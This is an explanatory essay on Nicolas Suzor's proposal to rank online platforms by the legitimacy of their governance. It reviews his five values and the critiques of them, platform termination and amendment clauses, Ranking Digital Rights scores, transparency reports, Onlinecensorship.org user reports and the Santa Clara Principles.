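# Nicolas Suzor's research agenda for evaluating the legitimacy of platform governance

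## What the 2018 review proposed and the values it rests on

Platform governance is researchers' term for how companies that run online services set and enforce rules for their users. Much of it is content moderation, which means deciding which posts and accounts to allow, hide, remove or suspend. The same company writes the rules, judges whether a user has broken them and carries out the penalty. Losing an account can do real damage to someone who sells goods or organises a campaign through a social network, and there is often nobody outside the company to complain to.

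In their 2018 review, *Evaluating the Legitimacy of Platform Governance*, Nicolas Suzor, Tess Van Geelen and Sarah Myers West proposed that scholars use an index to assess how well companies use this power. Suzor is a professor of law at Queensland University of Technology in Australia. According to the profile *Nicolas Suzor* by ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, he also sits on the Oversight Board, which hears appeals over what Facebook and Instagram allow or remove. The Board did not exist when the review appeared, but critics have since used it as a test case for ideas like his.

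Legitimacy here means that a company exercises its power in a way that meets accepted standards of good governance. Obeying the law is not enough, since a company can delete an account on a whim without breaking any law, and neither is being popular. In *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy*, Moss borrows a distinction from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge between perceived legitimacy, which is whether people accept an authority, and normative legitimacy, which is whether the authority has good grounds for its claim to be legitimate. A survey of users could measure acceptance, but an index of the kind Suzor and his co-authors want has to measure the grounds, which is harder. Mansbridge also holds that legitimacy comes in degrees, and a ranking would make little sense otherwise.

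### The index

Suzor and colleagues set out the values that they think should underpin an index of online intermediaries, such as social networks and telecommunications companies. Their eventual aim is to let scholars rank these companies against core human rights values and principles of legitimate governance, and track them from year to year. They also survey existing research on these companies, looking for gaps that researchers might fill together.

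This account of the review is based on its abstract and on related papers, including a critique, Haggart and Iglesias Keller's *Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance* (2021). In a 2020 draft of that article, they report that the review pairs human rights values with the procedural values of the rule of law, due process, transparency and participation in decision-making. The review surveys existing projects, including Ranking Digital Rights, which scores companies on their commitments to human rights.

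The abstract describes a plan to rank both "policies and practices", and including practices makes the plan much more demanding. Anyone can read a policy, but to learn how a company applies it, a researcher needs evidence about individual decisions, and the company holds most of that evidence.

### Why existing law does not supply the standard

Suzor (2016), in *Digital constitutionalism*, a draft of an article he published in 2018, argues for looking beyond the standards courts already use to judge power, because neither of the obvious bodies of law is adequate for judging platforms.

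Contract law treats a platform's user as a consumer who has obtained access by accepting the company's terms of service. A court can decide whether the company kept to those terms, but not whether it governed well. Suzor read the terms of fifteen large platforms and found that they usually reserve so much discretion to the company that there is little for it to breach. Constitutional law has the right concepts, such as freedom of speech and due process, but it binds states, and those rights have almost no legal weight against a private company. An unhappy user's main remedy is to leave. Suzor doubts that this helps much, since platforms compete little over their rules and a user who leaves an established network also leaves the people on it.

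A decade later, his reading of American law still appears accurate. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) covers dozens of disputes over removals and suspensions in which US courts have almost always treated moderation as private editorial policy, not government censorship. The law is more mixed elsewhere. Costello (2023), in *Faux ami?*, notes that some European legal systems extend constitutional guarantees to private contracts, and in Britain a public regulator, Ofcom, now implements the Online Safety Act of 2023. The gap is therefore widest in the United States, and Suzor concedes that his sample of contracts was weighted heavily toward that country.

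Suzor turns to the rule of law to fill the gap. This is the ideal that clear, stable, equally applied and fairly enforced rules should limit power. Lawyers developed it for governments, and Suzor applies it to platforms because they also regulate what people do. His wider project, which he calls digital constitutionalism, is to work out what limits should apply to power online, including private power. Yilma (2025), in *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, traces the term to Suzor's 2010 doctoral thesis. Celeste, in *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism*, credits him with the first consistent use of the term for limiting the power of private digital companies, and observes that many later authors have used it without defining it.

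### The five values

Suzor proposes that governance should be consensual, transparent, equally applied and relatively stable, fairly enforced, and respectful of human rights. In one dispute he discusses, mothers complained for years that Facebook removed their breastfeeding photographs under its rule against pornography. The company eventually explained that it would remove photographs showing a fully exposed breast if the child was not "actively engaged in nursing", but people continued to argue about what that meant. The observations suggested here for a researcher studying such a case are an illustration, not the review's own scheme.

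The first value on Suzor's list is consent. He considers it meaningful only if the important rules are clear, well known and unsurprising, the company genuinely consults users about changes, and users can leave without losing their work or contacts. Clicking to accept terms of service, which hardly anyone reads, is not enough. A researcher could check whether a mother would have found Facebook's rule on nursing photographs before she posted, whether Facebook consulted users before rewording it, and whether she can take her photographs elsewhere.

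Transparency requires companies to publish useful summaries of how they enforce their rules and to give details of particular actions. In the case of the photograph, an evaluator would look at whether Facebook told the mother it had removed the picture, and at how many pictures it removed under the same rule across the platform.

For equality and predictability, Suzor asks that users know the reasons for decisions that affect them, that companies enforce rules evenly, and that rules stay stable enough to guide behaviour. Researchers can easily observe a stated reason, but they can't tell from a single removal whether a company enforces its rules evenly. They have to find similar photographs and check whether the platform treated them the same way, as later researchers did with images on Instagram. Reports from users who believe that a platform wronged them, such as those the project Onlinecensorship.org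 collected, can suggest where to look, but they omit the photographs that platforms left up.

Due process covers what happens before and after a decision. Beforehand, the company should have valid criteria and a proper procedure for applying them. Afterwards, the user should have an appeal and an independent review. Researchers could record whether an appeal exists, who hears it and how often it succeeds. The last two matter because an appeal is worth very little if the same moderator just looks at the photograph again for a few seconds.

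Consent, transparency, equality and due process are procedural values, which concern how a platform makes and applies its rules. Respect for human rights is a substantive value because it concerns what the rules may contain. Suzor starts with procedure because people agree more about it. Protections such as clear rules and a fair hearing appear in nearly every theory of the rule of law, while substantive rights conflict with one another and vary between jurisdictions. He also thinks that no single list of substantive rights will suit every platform at all times. A small religious forum may reasonably forbid things that a general social network should permit, but its members can still expect notice and an appeal.

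A drawback of this order of work is that it leaves open whether a platform's rules are acceptable, which procedure alone can't settle. A platform that banned breastfeeding photographs outright would still do well on procedure if it consulted its users, announced the ban, enforced it on everyone and heard every appeal with care.

The theory is also in some tension with the index. Suzor writes in the draft that his values are not prescriptive, that they need not all apply in every case, and that there can be legitimate reasons for not wanting decisions to be accountable or predictable. In *Lawless*, his 2019 book on the same theme, he adds that legitimacy has no simple definition because it depends on context and constantly changes. A ranking, however, needs stable criteria and a weight for each. The five values don't determine, for example, how many points a platform should lose for having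 no appeals if it explains every removal in detail. Scholars could avoid this problem by publishing a separate score for each value, but a single league table would go well beyond what the theory supports.

### Is it really constitutionalism?

Costello, a legal scholar at Dublin City University, objects to the word "constitutionalism". She argues that it reassures people, and that companies can profit from the reassurance without offering the protections that ought to come with it. To show this, she sets out the minimum that anything constitutional should contain. The central authority, whether a state or a company, must be subject to structural restraints, and binding rules must compel it to observe them. The rules it makes for others must be clear, accessible, prospective and free from arbitrary enforcement. The people subject to those rules must have a right to rely on them and to challenge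 the authority when it breaks them. Costello also includes respect for a few basic rights, chiefly privacy and freedom of expression.

Suzor's account does best on this test, and she calls it the most substantively coherent of those she examines because it covers legal certainty, due process and equal application as well as rights. But she thinks it still falls short, because nothing in a standard obliges a platform to keep following it, and the platform sets the terms of its contract with users. Citizens under a constitution have their own power to limit the government, whereas users, on her account, have consumer rights and the option of leaving.

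Costello's main example is the Oversight Board. Meta, which owns Facebook, created and chartered the Board, which somewhat resembles a supreme court. But she argues that Meta could ignore the Board's decisions and breach only a contractual standard or a code of corporate governance. The arrangement also lets Meta and the Board each disown the other's unpopular choices. She prefers to call such arrangements "private policy", meaning rules that a company makes and applies in its own interests.

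This affects the index less than one might think, because Suzor argues that we should measure platforms against constitutional values, not that they already govern constitutionally. When he measures them, he finds that they perform poorly. Someone who dislikes the constitutional label could drop it and keep the measurements.

One part of the criticism is right, though. In the body of his draft, Suzor treats limiting power as the primary requirement of legitimacy, meaning that those who enforce the rules must themselves obey rules. But the list of five values at the end has no separate entry for this requirement. Equality and due process partly cover it, but a company could still get full marks on an index built from the list for an appeals system it is free to abolish. This seems simple to fix by having the index also measure whether anyone outside the company can make it keep its promises.

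Yilma, a founding member of the Digital Constitutionalism Network, defends digital constitutionalism by arguing that its critics have looked at only part of the movement. Civil society groups, governments and international bodies have all drafted bills of rights for the internet, so he thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the whole enterprise as camouflage for company policy. He suggests treating digital constitutionalism as an unfinished, gradual discourse that is meant to exhort. This is a fair answer to the charge of false advertising, but a weaker one to Costello's demand for binding restraints, because exhortation is not binding. Yilma also finds Suzor's 2010 thesis too narrow in its focus on the rule of law, which he regards as one constitutional principle among several.

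Legal scholars still use the idea. *From Private Regulation to Public Impact* (2025) applies it to very large online platforms, arguing that their private governance closely resembles public regulation. *Against digital constitutionalism* raises a more radical objection, treating private power online as a product of law rather than of its absence. Suzor partly acknowledges this in the draft, where he points out that the state grants the property rights on which platforms depend and enforces their contracts. But if the objection is right, scoring companies on their conduct does not address the laws that gave them so much freedom.

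### Who gets a say in the rules?

Haggart and Iglesias Keller focus more on who makes a platform's rules than on how the platform applies them. They borrow their framework from research on the European Union, particularly the work of the political scientist Vivien Schmidt. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected take part in making the rules, and output legitimacy depends on whether the results serve those people and fit their values. Throughput legitimacy, Schmidt's term for what lies between the two, is the quality of the process itself, including its transparency and accountability. Suzor's procedural values mostly measure throughput legitimacy.

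The two authors apply the framework to four cases: the Oversight Board; proposals to leave disputes over online content to courts; a human rights framework by David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression; and the British government's 2019 Online Harms White Paper. They find that all except the British plan rely mainly on throughput. The Board is a clear example. Facebook consulted widely on its design, holding workshops with 650 people from 88 countries and receiving 1,206 answers to an online questionnaire. But Facebook had about 2.5 billion users at the time, and the content rules that the Board applies remained its own. This reliance on throughput matters because, on Schmidt's theory, people expect good procedure and give an authority little credit for it, while bad procedure can discredit everything else the authority does.

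They make a similar complaint about the 2018 review. They commend it for addressing legitimacy directly, but say that it discusses values and process at length and gives little attention to who may set the rules. Among the evaluation projects it surveys, only Ranking Digital Rights addresses this at all, and it assesses only whether a company engages with outside groups, which is a poor substitute for a citizen's right to take part in government. They add that the review does not deal with conflicts between rights, such as free expression and freedom from discrimination, and that it takes private rule-making by global platforms as given, leaving the state no role as a regulator.

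The general finding rests on four cases that Haggart and Iglesias Keller chose as typical, and one of them, the courts, fits badly. Courts are organs of the state, and Haggart and Iglesias Keller say that input legitimacy may at first glance be the strongest argument for using them. The finding therefore depends mostly on the Board and Kaye's framework. The British plan's advantage is that voters can replace the Parliament that would set up the regulator, and Parliament can change the scheme. Turnout was not an advantage, since the plan's consultation drew only 2,439 respondents.

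The point is more difficult to answer as a criticism of the review. Suzor's value of consent does call for consultation, but he says that full democracy is not required of platforms and is not always desirable. His book *Lawless* partly answers the complaint about the state. In it, he gives courts and legislatures a role, wants human rights to guide governments towards binding laws, and calls for new institutions to monitor companies. He also warns that it would be disastrous to hold platforms directly to the standards of states, which need a great deal of bureaucracy to be legitimate. Even so, a central part of his plan is to press companies to set limits on themselves, which still leaves them writing their own rules.

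Moss agrees with Haggart and Iglesias Keller that regulation by democratic governments is more legitimate than self-regulation, but he points out that nobody elects regulators. Digital regulators are under pressure to move fast, adapt their rules and work closely with the industry, and each of these can distance them further from the public. He wants regulators to justify their decisions to the people affected, and those people to have the means to test and shape the justifications.

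In 2009 Facebook promised that a user vote on changes to its terms would bind the company if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. Suzor recounts that it had abandoned binding votes by the end of 2012, although 88 per cent of the 668,872 people who voted opposed the change. The voters made up less than one per cent of the membership, so the result did not count. An annual index that covered participation would have credited Facebook for introducing binding votes and, a few years later, recorded their removal.

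## Judging platforms by their contracts and published disclosures

Contracts are attractive evidence because they are public and researchers can compare them across companies without permission. Facebook, for example, wrote its promise of a binding vote into its terms of service, so anyone could read the promise and, a few years later, see that it was gone. In the 2016 draft that sets out his five values, Suzor compared the contracts of fifteen of the largest English-language social media platforms.

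### Fifteen contracts

Suzor chose the platforms by traffic, reasoning that the largest have the most effect on people's civil and political rights. The list runs from Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn down to MeetMe, ClassMates and Ask.fm. Two of the three traffic measures he used covered only the United States, which biased the sample. It omits YouTube and, apart from VK, a Russian network, most of the big platforms in other languages. Suzor accepted the bias for a first study because it kept the contracts mostly under American law or similar systems.

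Suzor read each contract for five things: limits on the company's power, procedures for suspending and closing accounts, transparency about the rules and their enforcement, how the rules change, and how disputes are resolved.

The fifteen contracts hardly differed in the power they gave companies. Suzor writes in *The responsibilities of platforms* (2016), the published abstract of the study, that all of them gave the company "broad, unfettered discretion". Most let the company close an account at any time, for any reason or none. All of them let it remove users' posts, and LinkedIn reserved the right to do so "in our sole discretion, with or without notice".

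The contracts did better on clarity. More than half used plainer English, which Suzor calls a major change over the previous decade, and Twitter, Pinterest, Tumblr and Tagged added short explanatory notes. But many were still too long and complex for a lay reader, and they often incorporated other documents, such as privacy and advertising policies. Community guidelines were easier to read but often had little legal weight. No platform promised that its guidelines were complete, so each could enforce unwritten rules. Terms are still spread across several documents. X's *California Terms of Service Report*, filed with the state's attorney general, defines its terms as a legal agreement plus separate sets of rules and policies.

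None of the fifteen platforms set up a formal internal procedure for resolving disputes. Six required binding arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court, and three of those agreed to pay the costs. Almost all made users bring disputes in the platform's home jurisdiction, and a few barred class actions. Every platform excluded its liability or capped it at a sum such as $100, so a user in Brisbane who wrongly lost an account might have recovered less than the cost of travelling to California to sue.

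Suzor reports many of these findings as rough counts, such as "most" or "a small number", and does not score each platform. The findings cannot be used to rank the platforms, but they suggest what an index should measure. They are a decade old, and two of the platforms, Google+ and Vine, have since closed.

### Scoring a termination clause

The most basic requirement of the rule of law is that nobody should exercise power arbitrarily. Until May 2009, Facebook's contract allowed the company to close an account "for any reason, or no reason, at any time in its sole discretion". That clause fails this requirement outright, because no closure, however unfair, could breach it.

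After users protested, Facebook replaced its terms with a "Statement of Rights and Responsibilities". The company could now withdraw its service from people who violated the "letter or spirit" of the Statement, or who would "otherwise create risk or possible legal exposure". These grounds rule out very little, because the "spirit" of a rule can cover conduct that no rule mentions, and almost any controversial user creates some risk. A checklist that covered only whether the clause gives grounds for closing an account would therefore overstate how much it limits Facebook. Suzor thought this the most generous clause in his sample, but still judged the change mainly cosmetic.

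The clause has improved since then. Meta's *Terms of Service*, which the monitoring service ConductAtlas dates to January 2025, let the company disable an account if the user has "clearly, seriously or repeatedly breached" its rules, or on a few other grounds, such as long inactivity. Meta also says it will notify the user and explain any options for a review. But because of the word "or", a clear but trivial first breach is enough, and Meta decides "in our discretion" whether a breach qualifies. It can also skip the notice for several reasons, including to avoid harm to its users or legal liability. The clause deserves partial credit on a scale of full, partial and none.

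X, formerly Twitter, still reserves broad discretion to close accounts. ConductAtlas' *Account Termination for Commercial Inviability or Legal Risk* quotes the American terms as they stood in July 2026. They list five grounds for closing an account, including that serving the user is "no longer commercially viable". They also let X close an account, where the law permits, "for any other reason or no reason at our convenience", which makes the five grounds redundant. X changed its terms again in October 2026, but its summary of the changes does not mention this clause.

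The version for users in the European Union and Britain omits the words about convenience, and ConductAtlas suggests that European consumer law may be the reason. If so, that slightly supports the critics who expect more from legislation than from standards that companies set for themselves. The difference also complicates scoring, because X would earn different marks for the same clause depending on where the user lives.

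### Changing the rules

All fifteen companies in Suzor's study could change their terms unilaterally. About half accepted some responsibility to tell users about changes, by email or by a notice on the site. Several left users to keep checking the terms. Only Facebook promised users a chance to comment before changes took effect, the one remaining part of its experiment with voting.

That experiment began with a backlash in 2009, when Facebook proposed new terms without properly consulting its users. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, responded by calling the terms a "governing document" and promising users a lot of input. A binding vote would have been a stronger form of consent than anything else in the sample, but the result was binding only if 30 per cent of active users voted. By the end of 2012 Facebook had more than a billion registered users, so the threshold was probably about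 300 million votes, several hundred times the number cast. An evaluator who gave credit for the clause without working out how many votes it required would have badly overrated it.

Advance notice of changes, at least, seems to have become more common. Meta now promises 30 days' notice of changes to its terms unless the law requires them, and says it will make only reasonable changes. X gave about 30 days' notice of the updates that took effect in November 2024 and October 2026. The October 2026 update, which X summarises in *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), sends disputes with users outside Europe to courts in Texas, or to arbitration if those courts are unavailable, and waives jury trials where the law allows. Both companies treat continued use of the service after a change as acceptance, which falls well short of consent in Suzor's sense.

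### How Ranking Digital Rights keeps score

Ranking Digital Rights is the existing project most similar to the index that Suzor and his co-authors proposed. It has published rankings since 2015, and its *Methods & Standards* describes 58 indicators on corporate governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Several overlap with Suzor's study, covering whether a company's rules are easy to find and understand, whether it tells users directly when the rules change, and whether users can appeal. Others cover whether it explains how it enforces its rules and publishes figures on the posts and accounts it restricts.

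Each indicator consists of narrower questions, called elements. A company gets 100 points for full disclosure on an element, 50 for partial disclosure and 0 for no disclosure. Elements that do not apply are left out of the average. For example, if a company earns full credit on one of an indicator's five elements, partial credit on two and no credit on the fourth, and the fifth does not apply, it scores 50 for that indicator. The overall score is an average across all the indicators, which is one way to decide how much each indicator should count.

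One team of researchers collects the evidence and a second team checks it. Staff settle disagreements and compare the companies for consistency. Each company then sees its preliminary results and can object, but it can raise its score only by pointing to a public document. Staff check consistency once more before they calculate the final scores. If a company's policies vary by country, they read the version for its home market, so X's milder European clause would not improve its score.

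Relying only on public documents lets outsiders check the results. It also limits what readers can conclude from them, because a company gets no credit for a fair procedure it doesn't publish and can get full credit for a well-written policy that its moderators ignore.

The most recent ranking of platforms, from April 2025, covers 14 companies and 43 services. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) reports that no company scored above 50 per cent and that Microsoft came first with exactly 50. X fell from first place to seventh, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025). Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) shows that X's score dropped by 14.62 points, the largest fall in the index's history. After Elon Musk took the company private, it stopped disclosing how it oversees human rights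 and published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023. The report it published in September 2024 did not count because it came a month after the cut-off date. Findings like this are the reason to repeat an index, since a single reading of X's documents in 2025 would have shown a mediocre company but not how far its score had fallen.

The overall ranking is a poor guide to content moderation, however. Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*, a summary of the 2025 data, also gives scores for a group of indicators on policy enforcement, where the average was 34 per cent:

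| Company | Overall score | Policy enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 42% |
| Apple | 44% | 12% |
| ByteDance (owner of TikTok) | 43% | 62% |
| X | 40% | 43% |

Apple finished above ByteDance overall despite scoring about a fifth as much on enforcement. X's second place on enforcement is more surprising, given its missing transparency reports. The enforcement indicators reward clear rules as well as published data about enforcing them, so a company can earn many points for its rules while publishing little data, which may explain X's rank.

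Keeping such an index going is hard. The 2018 review aimed to track companies from year to year, but the last two platform rankings were three years apart. In January 2024 Ranking Digital Rights moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance. Yahoo had done comparatively well, but the next edition dropped it because its private-equity owners did not fit the Alliance's selection criteria. Ranking Digital Rights has since announced, in *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, that it is independent again.

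The 2018 proposal also included telecommunications companies, which Ranking Digital Rights ranks separately. In the latest ranking, from June 2026, Telefónica scored highest of the twelve companies, with 57 per cent. Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026) reports that for the first time all twelve disclosed some kind of human rights assessment. None published data on the content or accounts they restrict under their own policies.

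There is little sign that low scores shame companies into changing. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, wrote to all 14 platform companies with recommendations based on the 2025 results, and by 20 October only Meta and Microsoft had replied. The most improved companies were Chinese, and Ranking Digital Rights itself attributes their progress to a government crackdown and pressure from international investors.

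### What companies report about their own moderation

Many companies also publish transparency reports, which contain figures on government demands and, increasingly, on their own moderation. In *How transparent are transparency reports?*, Urman and Makhortykh (2023) examined 13 such reports from ten large companies. They started with the latest reports available in November 2021 and added others published up to August 2022. They checked each report for the figures called for in the Santa Clara Principles, a set of recommendations by academics and human rights advocates. The sample makes the industry look somewhat more transparent than it is, because it excludes platforms with no report at all, such as Telegram and WeChat.

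Only Snapchat fully met the request for the number of posts removed and accounts suspended, broken down by country and type of violation. No company fully met the request for figures on appeals, and eight of the reports gave no total number of appeals. TikTok published the number of successful appeals but not the number of unsuccessful appeals, so readers could not calculate the success rate, which is the figure an evaluator of due process most needs. Users can abuse reporting tools to silence others, but none of the companies said how many reports came from bots.

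The companies disclosed more about government demands than about their own decisions. Every report except the one from Twitch, a video-streaming service, gave the number of government demands by country, although Amazon's figures covered only demands for user data. Suzor noticed the same imbalance in 2016. He pointed out that companies' commercial interests match their users' interests when they resist government interference, but that no comparable alliance presses companies to explain their own decisions. Urman and Makhortykh suspect that some companies report selectively to manage their image. Their data are consistent with this but can't establish a motive, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how companies choose what to report.

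These reports were published before the European Union's Digital Services Act began to apply, so some of the gaps may have narrowed. But Ranking Digital Rights found in 2025 that Meta still grouped much of its reporting under a broad category called "content actioned", which makes it impossible to tell how often the company deletes a post, bans an account or adds a fact-checking label.

Published rules can also differ from the instructions that moderators work from. In 2012 the website Gawker obtained two versions of the manual that Facebook gave its outsourced moderators. As Suzor recounts, the manual prohibited photographs of illegal drugs except marijuana, and it allowed pictures of crushed heads if no insides were visible. The public learned these details through a leak. Even the manual recorded only what Facebook told its moderators to do, and a researcher would need to see the posts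 to find out whether they did it.

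## What users reported to Onlinecensorship.org

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, launched the website Onlinecensorship.org in November 2015 to collect accounts from users whose posts had been removed. Such users usually know what the post contained and what, if anything, the company told them about the removal. EFF's partner in the launch was Visualizing Impact, which applies data journalism and design to social issues. EFF traces the website to a post on the band Coldplay's Facebook page supporting a project called "Freedom for Palestine". Facebook removed the post after several users reported it as abusive, although it had nearly 7,000 comments, most of them supportive.

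Anyone who had lost a post or an account on one of six platforms, including Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, could fill in a questionnaire about what had happened and how it affected them. Attaching screenshots as evidence was optional. In *Unfriending Censorship*, Anderson, Stender and colleagues (2016) analysed the 161 usable submissions from the first four months, 119 of which concerned Facebook. The sample was heavily skewed towards the United States and towards English, the site's only language at the time.

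Some of these reports describe failures that reading a policy would not reveal. Facebook's rules by then allowed photographs of women actively breastfeeding, but one user reported that Facebook removed such a photograph, suspended the account, and restored neither after an appeal. A single report doesn't show how often Facebook removed photographs that its rules allowed. Without the photograph, it also doesn't show that the rules allowed this one.

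Only four users got a post or an account back, while almost fifty said they never received a response. This is partly because Facebook and Instagram took appeals only from people who had lost a profile or, on Facebook, a page. Someone who had lost a single photograph could complain but could not formally appeal.

Facebook also restricted one team member's account for 24 hours after they posted a picture from a breast cancer awareness campaign that showed an exposed breast. During the ban, the team member could not manage the pages they ran for work but could still buy advertisements.

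### What 380 users understood

Users who get no explanation tend to come up with their own. West (2018), in *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, surveyed 519 people who had experienced moderation and examined their folk theories, the informal beliefs people form about how a system works. According to Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, her respondents' main explanations included human intervention and moderators' biases. West, a co-author of the 2018 review, was the site's project strategist.

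Suzor, West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, read 380 reports that users had sent to the site between November 2015 and August 2017. They looked for recurring themes, and especially for complaints that arose from a lack of information. One report could count under several headings:

| What the user reported | Reports | Share of 380 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure what content triggered the action | 108 | 28% |
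| Confident of understanding the action | 190 | 50% |
| Offered their own explanation of the platform's motives | 214 | 56% |
| Suspected political motives | 96 | 25% |
| Believed that automation was involved | 50 | 13% |
| Suspected hidden or undisclosed restrictions | 17 | 4% |

The 190 users who felt confident that they understood the decision could still have been wrong. Together with the 214 users who offered their own explanations, they total 404, which is 24 more than the number of reports, so at least 24 users must have felt confident while relying on a theory of their own. One user welcomed a suspension from Twitter over "Pizzagate", a debunked conspiracy theory about child trafficking, as proof of a cover-up.

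A report from Australia shows how users can come to suspect bias when they aren't told which post broke the rules. Facebook suspended a page to which many people contributed, telling its owner only that one of the posts contained "malicious or misleading content". The owner guessed that it was either a post about authoritarianism in American politics or one about Chinese plans for a global power grid. Both were political, and the owner concluded that the suspension was "politically motivated censorship". The owner contacted Facebook's support staff and offered to delete the offending post. The staff still did not identify it, and replied that the company had a no-tolerance policy and would not restore the page.

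The owner's guess may have been right, but the trigger could equally have been something else, such as a misleading link from another contributor. If Facebook had named the post, the owner could have checked the guess and perhaps dropped it, or argued that the post broke no rule. As the owner describes it, Facebook did badly on transparency and due process even if the post deserved removal.

The reports are much weaker evidence of bias itself. One conservative user blamed young Facebook staff steeped in identity politics, while another user suspected male moderators hostile to feminists and minorities. Inconsistent moderation could produce both complaints without any overall bias. Claims of shadowbanning (hiding or demoting posts without telling the user) are even harder to check. A Twitter user with a farm shop compared their tweets in an ordinary browser and in Tor, which disguises the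 user's location, and found some missing from the ordinary one. Suzor and colleagues could not verify this, but thought that if it was true, Twitter had probably withheld the tweets in certain countries.

The percentages in the table describe only the people who wrote in. Suzor and colleagues point out that these people were a tiny proportion of moderated users and perhaps more aggrieved than average. Someone who thought a removal was fair had little reason to fill in the form. People who had complained about abuse that a platform then left up are also missing, so the reports are almost entirely complaints that platforms remove too much.

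The article discloses that two of its four authors had helped to develop the site. This matters because the site existed to press companies for more openness, and somebody had to judge which statements counted as users' own rationalisations. The finding that some notices did not identify the post seems fairly safe, since a few honest reports are enough to support it. But the figure of 108 out of 380 does not measure how often platforms confuse their users, let alone how often they make mistakes.

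### What to tell a moderated user

The article's recommendations follow from these gaps. When a company removes a post or suspends an account, it should identify the content, by a link or an extract, and the rule it broke. It should say how it found the content, for example through a complaint or automated detection, and which people or automated processes made the decision. It should also keep the notice available, because a message that disappears from the app is little help in an appeal.

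Identifying the post should be easy, since the moderator presumably has it on screen, but saying who complained is harder. Due process ordinarily entitles people to know their accuser, but when Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, revealed who had reported a neo-Nazi website, others used the names to harass the complainants. Suzor and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose the source when it was a government or the company's own systems, and leave open how much to reveal about private complainants. They also want general information about who the moderators are and how companies train them, but don't ask for individual moderators' names.

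Even a complete notice may teach a user little. Facebook banned one user for three days over an anti-gay slur, after an earlier ban for calling rape a natural instinct. The user thought these were just opinions and complained that pages mocking autism never got banned. Naming the rule the user broke would not answer that complaint. West argues that moderation should educate users instead of punishing them, and the first ban had apparently taught this user nothing.

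Her approach helps people who don't know the rules or see their point more than it helps people who understand a rule and reject it. Anderson and colleagues describe an award-winning photographer whom Facebook banned several times, for 30 days each, over fine art nudes. Facebook allowed nude paintings, and the photographer considered the photographs just as much art. Explaining the rule better won't settle that dispute, because it is about what the rule should be.

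### Why totals are not enough

Suzor and colleagues argue that nobody can judge the quality of decisions from the totals in companies' transparency reports. Suppose Facebook reported removing 10,000 photographs in a quarter under its nudity rule. The total would be the same whether every photograph broke the rule or 3,000 of them showed breastfeeding, which the rule allows. A fall to 8,000 in the next quarter might reflect better moderation, laxer enforcement or fewer nude photographs.

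Figures on appeals help somewhat, but they cover only people who appealed. In the site's first report, six users had lost accounts under Facebook's real-name policy and had not appealed, and three of them said they did not know they could.

Individual notices aren't enough either, because each goes to one user and researchers can rarely collect them in a usable form. The article therefore calls for disaggregated data, meaning records of individual decisions, so that researchers can examine how a platform treated particular kinds of posts, compare platforms and follow changes over time. Researchers could also use these records to investigate problems that nobody anticipated when the company decided what data to publish.

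This is a lot to ask, because records detailed enough to check a decision would have to include the post or a good description of it, and many removed posts are private or abusive. Companies were also becoming less transparent at the time. Facebook further restricted researchers' access after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. The authors speculate that platforms withhold detailed data because releasing it might lead to limits on their power, but they offer no direct evidence.

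### The Santa Clara Principles

Suzor and West helped write *The Santa Clara Principles*, which appeared in May 2018 and drew partly on preliminary findings from the 380 reports. The original version, by Raicu, Suzor and colleagues, has three parts: numbers, notice and appeal. The notice principle closely matches the article's advice. The appeal principle calls for review by a person who took no part in the first decision, a chance for the user to add information, and an answer that gives reasons.

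The numbers principle covers less than the article recommends. Its figures are still totals, even when broken down by the rule broken and by who flagged the content, and Suzor and colleagues describe them as only a useful starting point.

EFF's *Santa Clara Principles Open Consultation Report* (2021) records that twelve major companies, including Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Reddit, had endorsed the principles, but only Reddit had implemented them in full, so an index that awarded points for endorsement would have scored Facebook and Reddit equally.

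The same consultation, which drew nearly thirty submissions from roughly eighteen countries, led to a second version of the Santa Clara Principles. The most consistent request was for moderators who understand the language and context of what they judge. The new version includes this. Under it, companies should also tell users when a government was involved and publish how many appeals succeed and fail. It covers advertising and the demotion of posts as well as removals, but only when a company acts against a user for breaking its rules. The drafters considered including recommendation systems but decided this was unworkable because such systems make choices too often. A user whose posts stop reaching people because of a recommendation system may therefore still have no claim to a notice.

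European law now requires much the same kind of notice as the revised principles, although they were not meant as a template for regulation. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires companies to tell affected users the facts behind a restriction, its legal or contractual ground, any use of automation, and the options for redress. Platforms also send these statements to an official database.

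### Newer evidence from moderated users

Some users still report getting no reasons, despite the legal duty to give them. Traficom's *Are you aware of your rights online?* covers a survey of 3,000 adults that the Finnish communications regulator commissioned in late 2025. Among those whose posts or accounts a platform had acted against, 44 per cent received a notice with reasons, 38 per cent a notice without reasons and 16 per cent no notice. Unlike Onlinecensorship.org, the survey did not rely on people seeking out a campaign website. However, 12 per cent of consumers in the survey felt that a service had removed or restricted their content without justification, or had deleted their account. If only this group was asked about notices, the results also leave out users who thought a removal was fair.

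A Czech survey from January and February 2026 had similar results. CEDMO, a media research project led by Charles University, reports in *We Have European Rules, but No Protection* that 8 per cent of its 1,524 respondents had lost content in the past year. In 45 per cent of cases they did not know who had removed it. Half of those affected appealed, and 14 per cent of those who appealed succeeded, which is about nine people. CEDMO also calls politics the most common "reason" for removal, at 24 per cent. But CEDMO asked respondents what the removed post was about, and a platform can remove a political post because it contains a threat or a slur.

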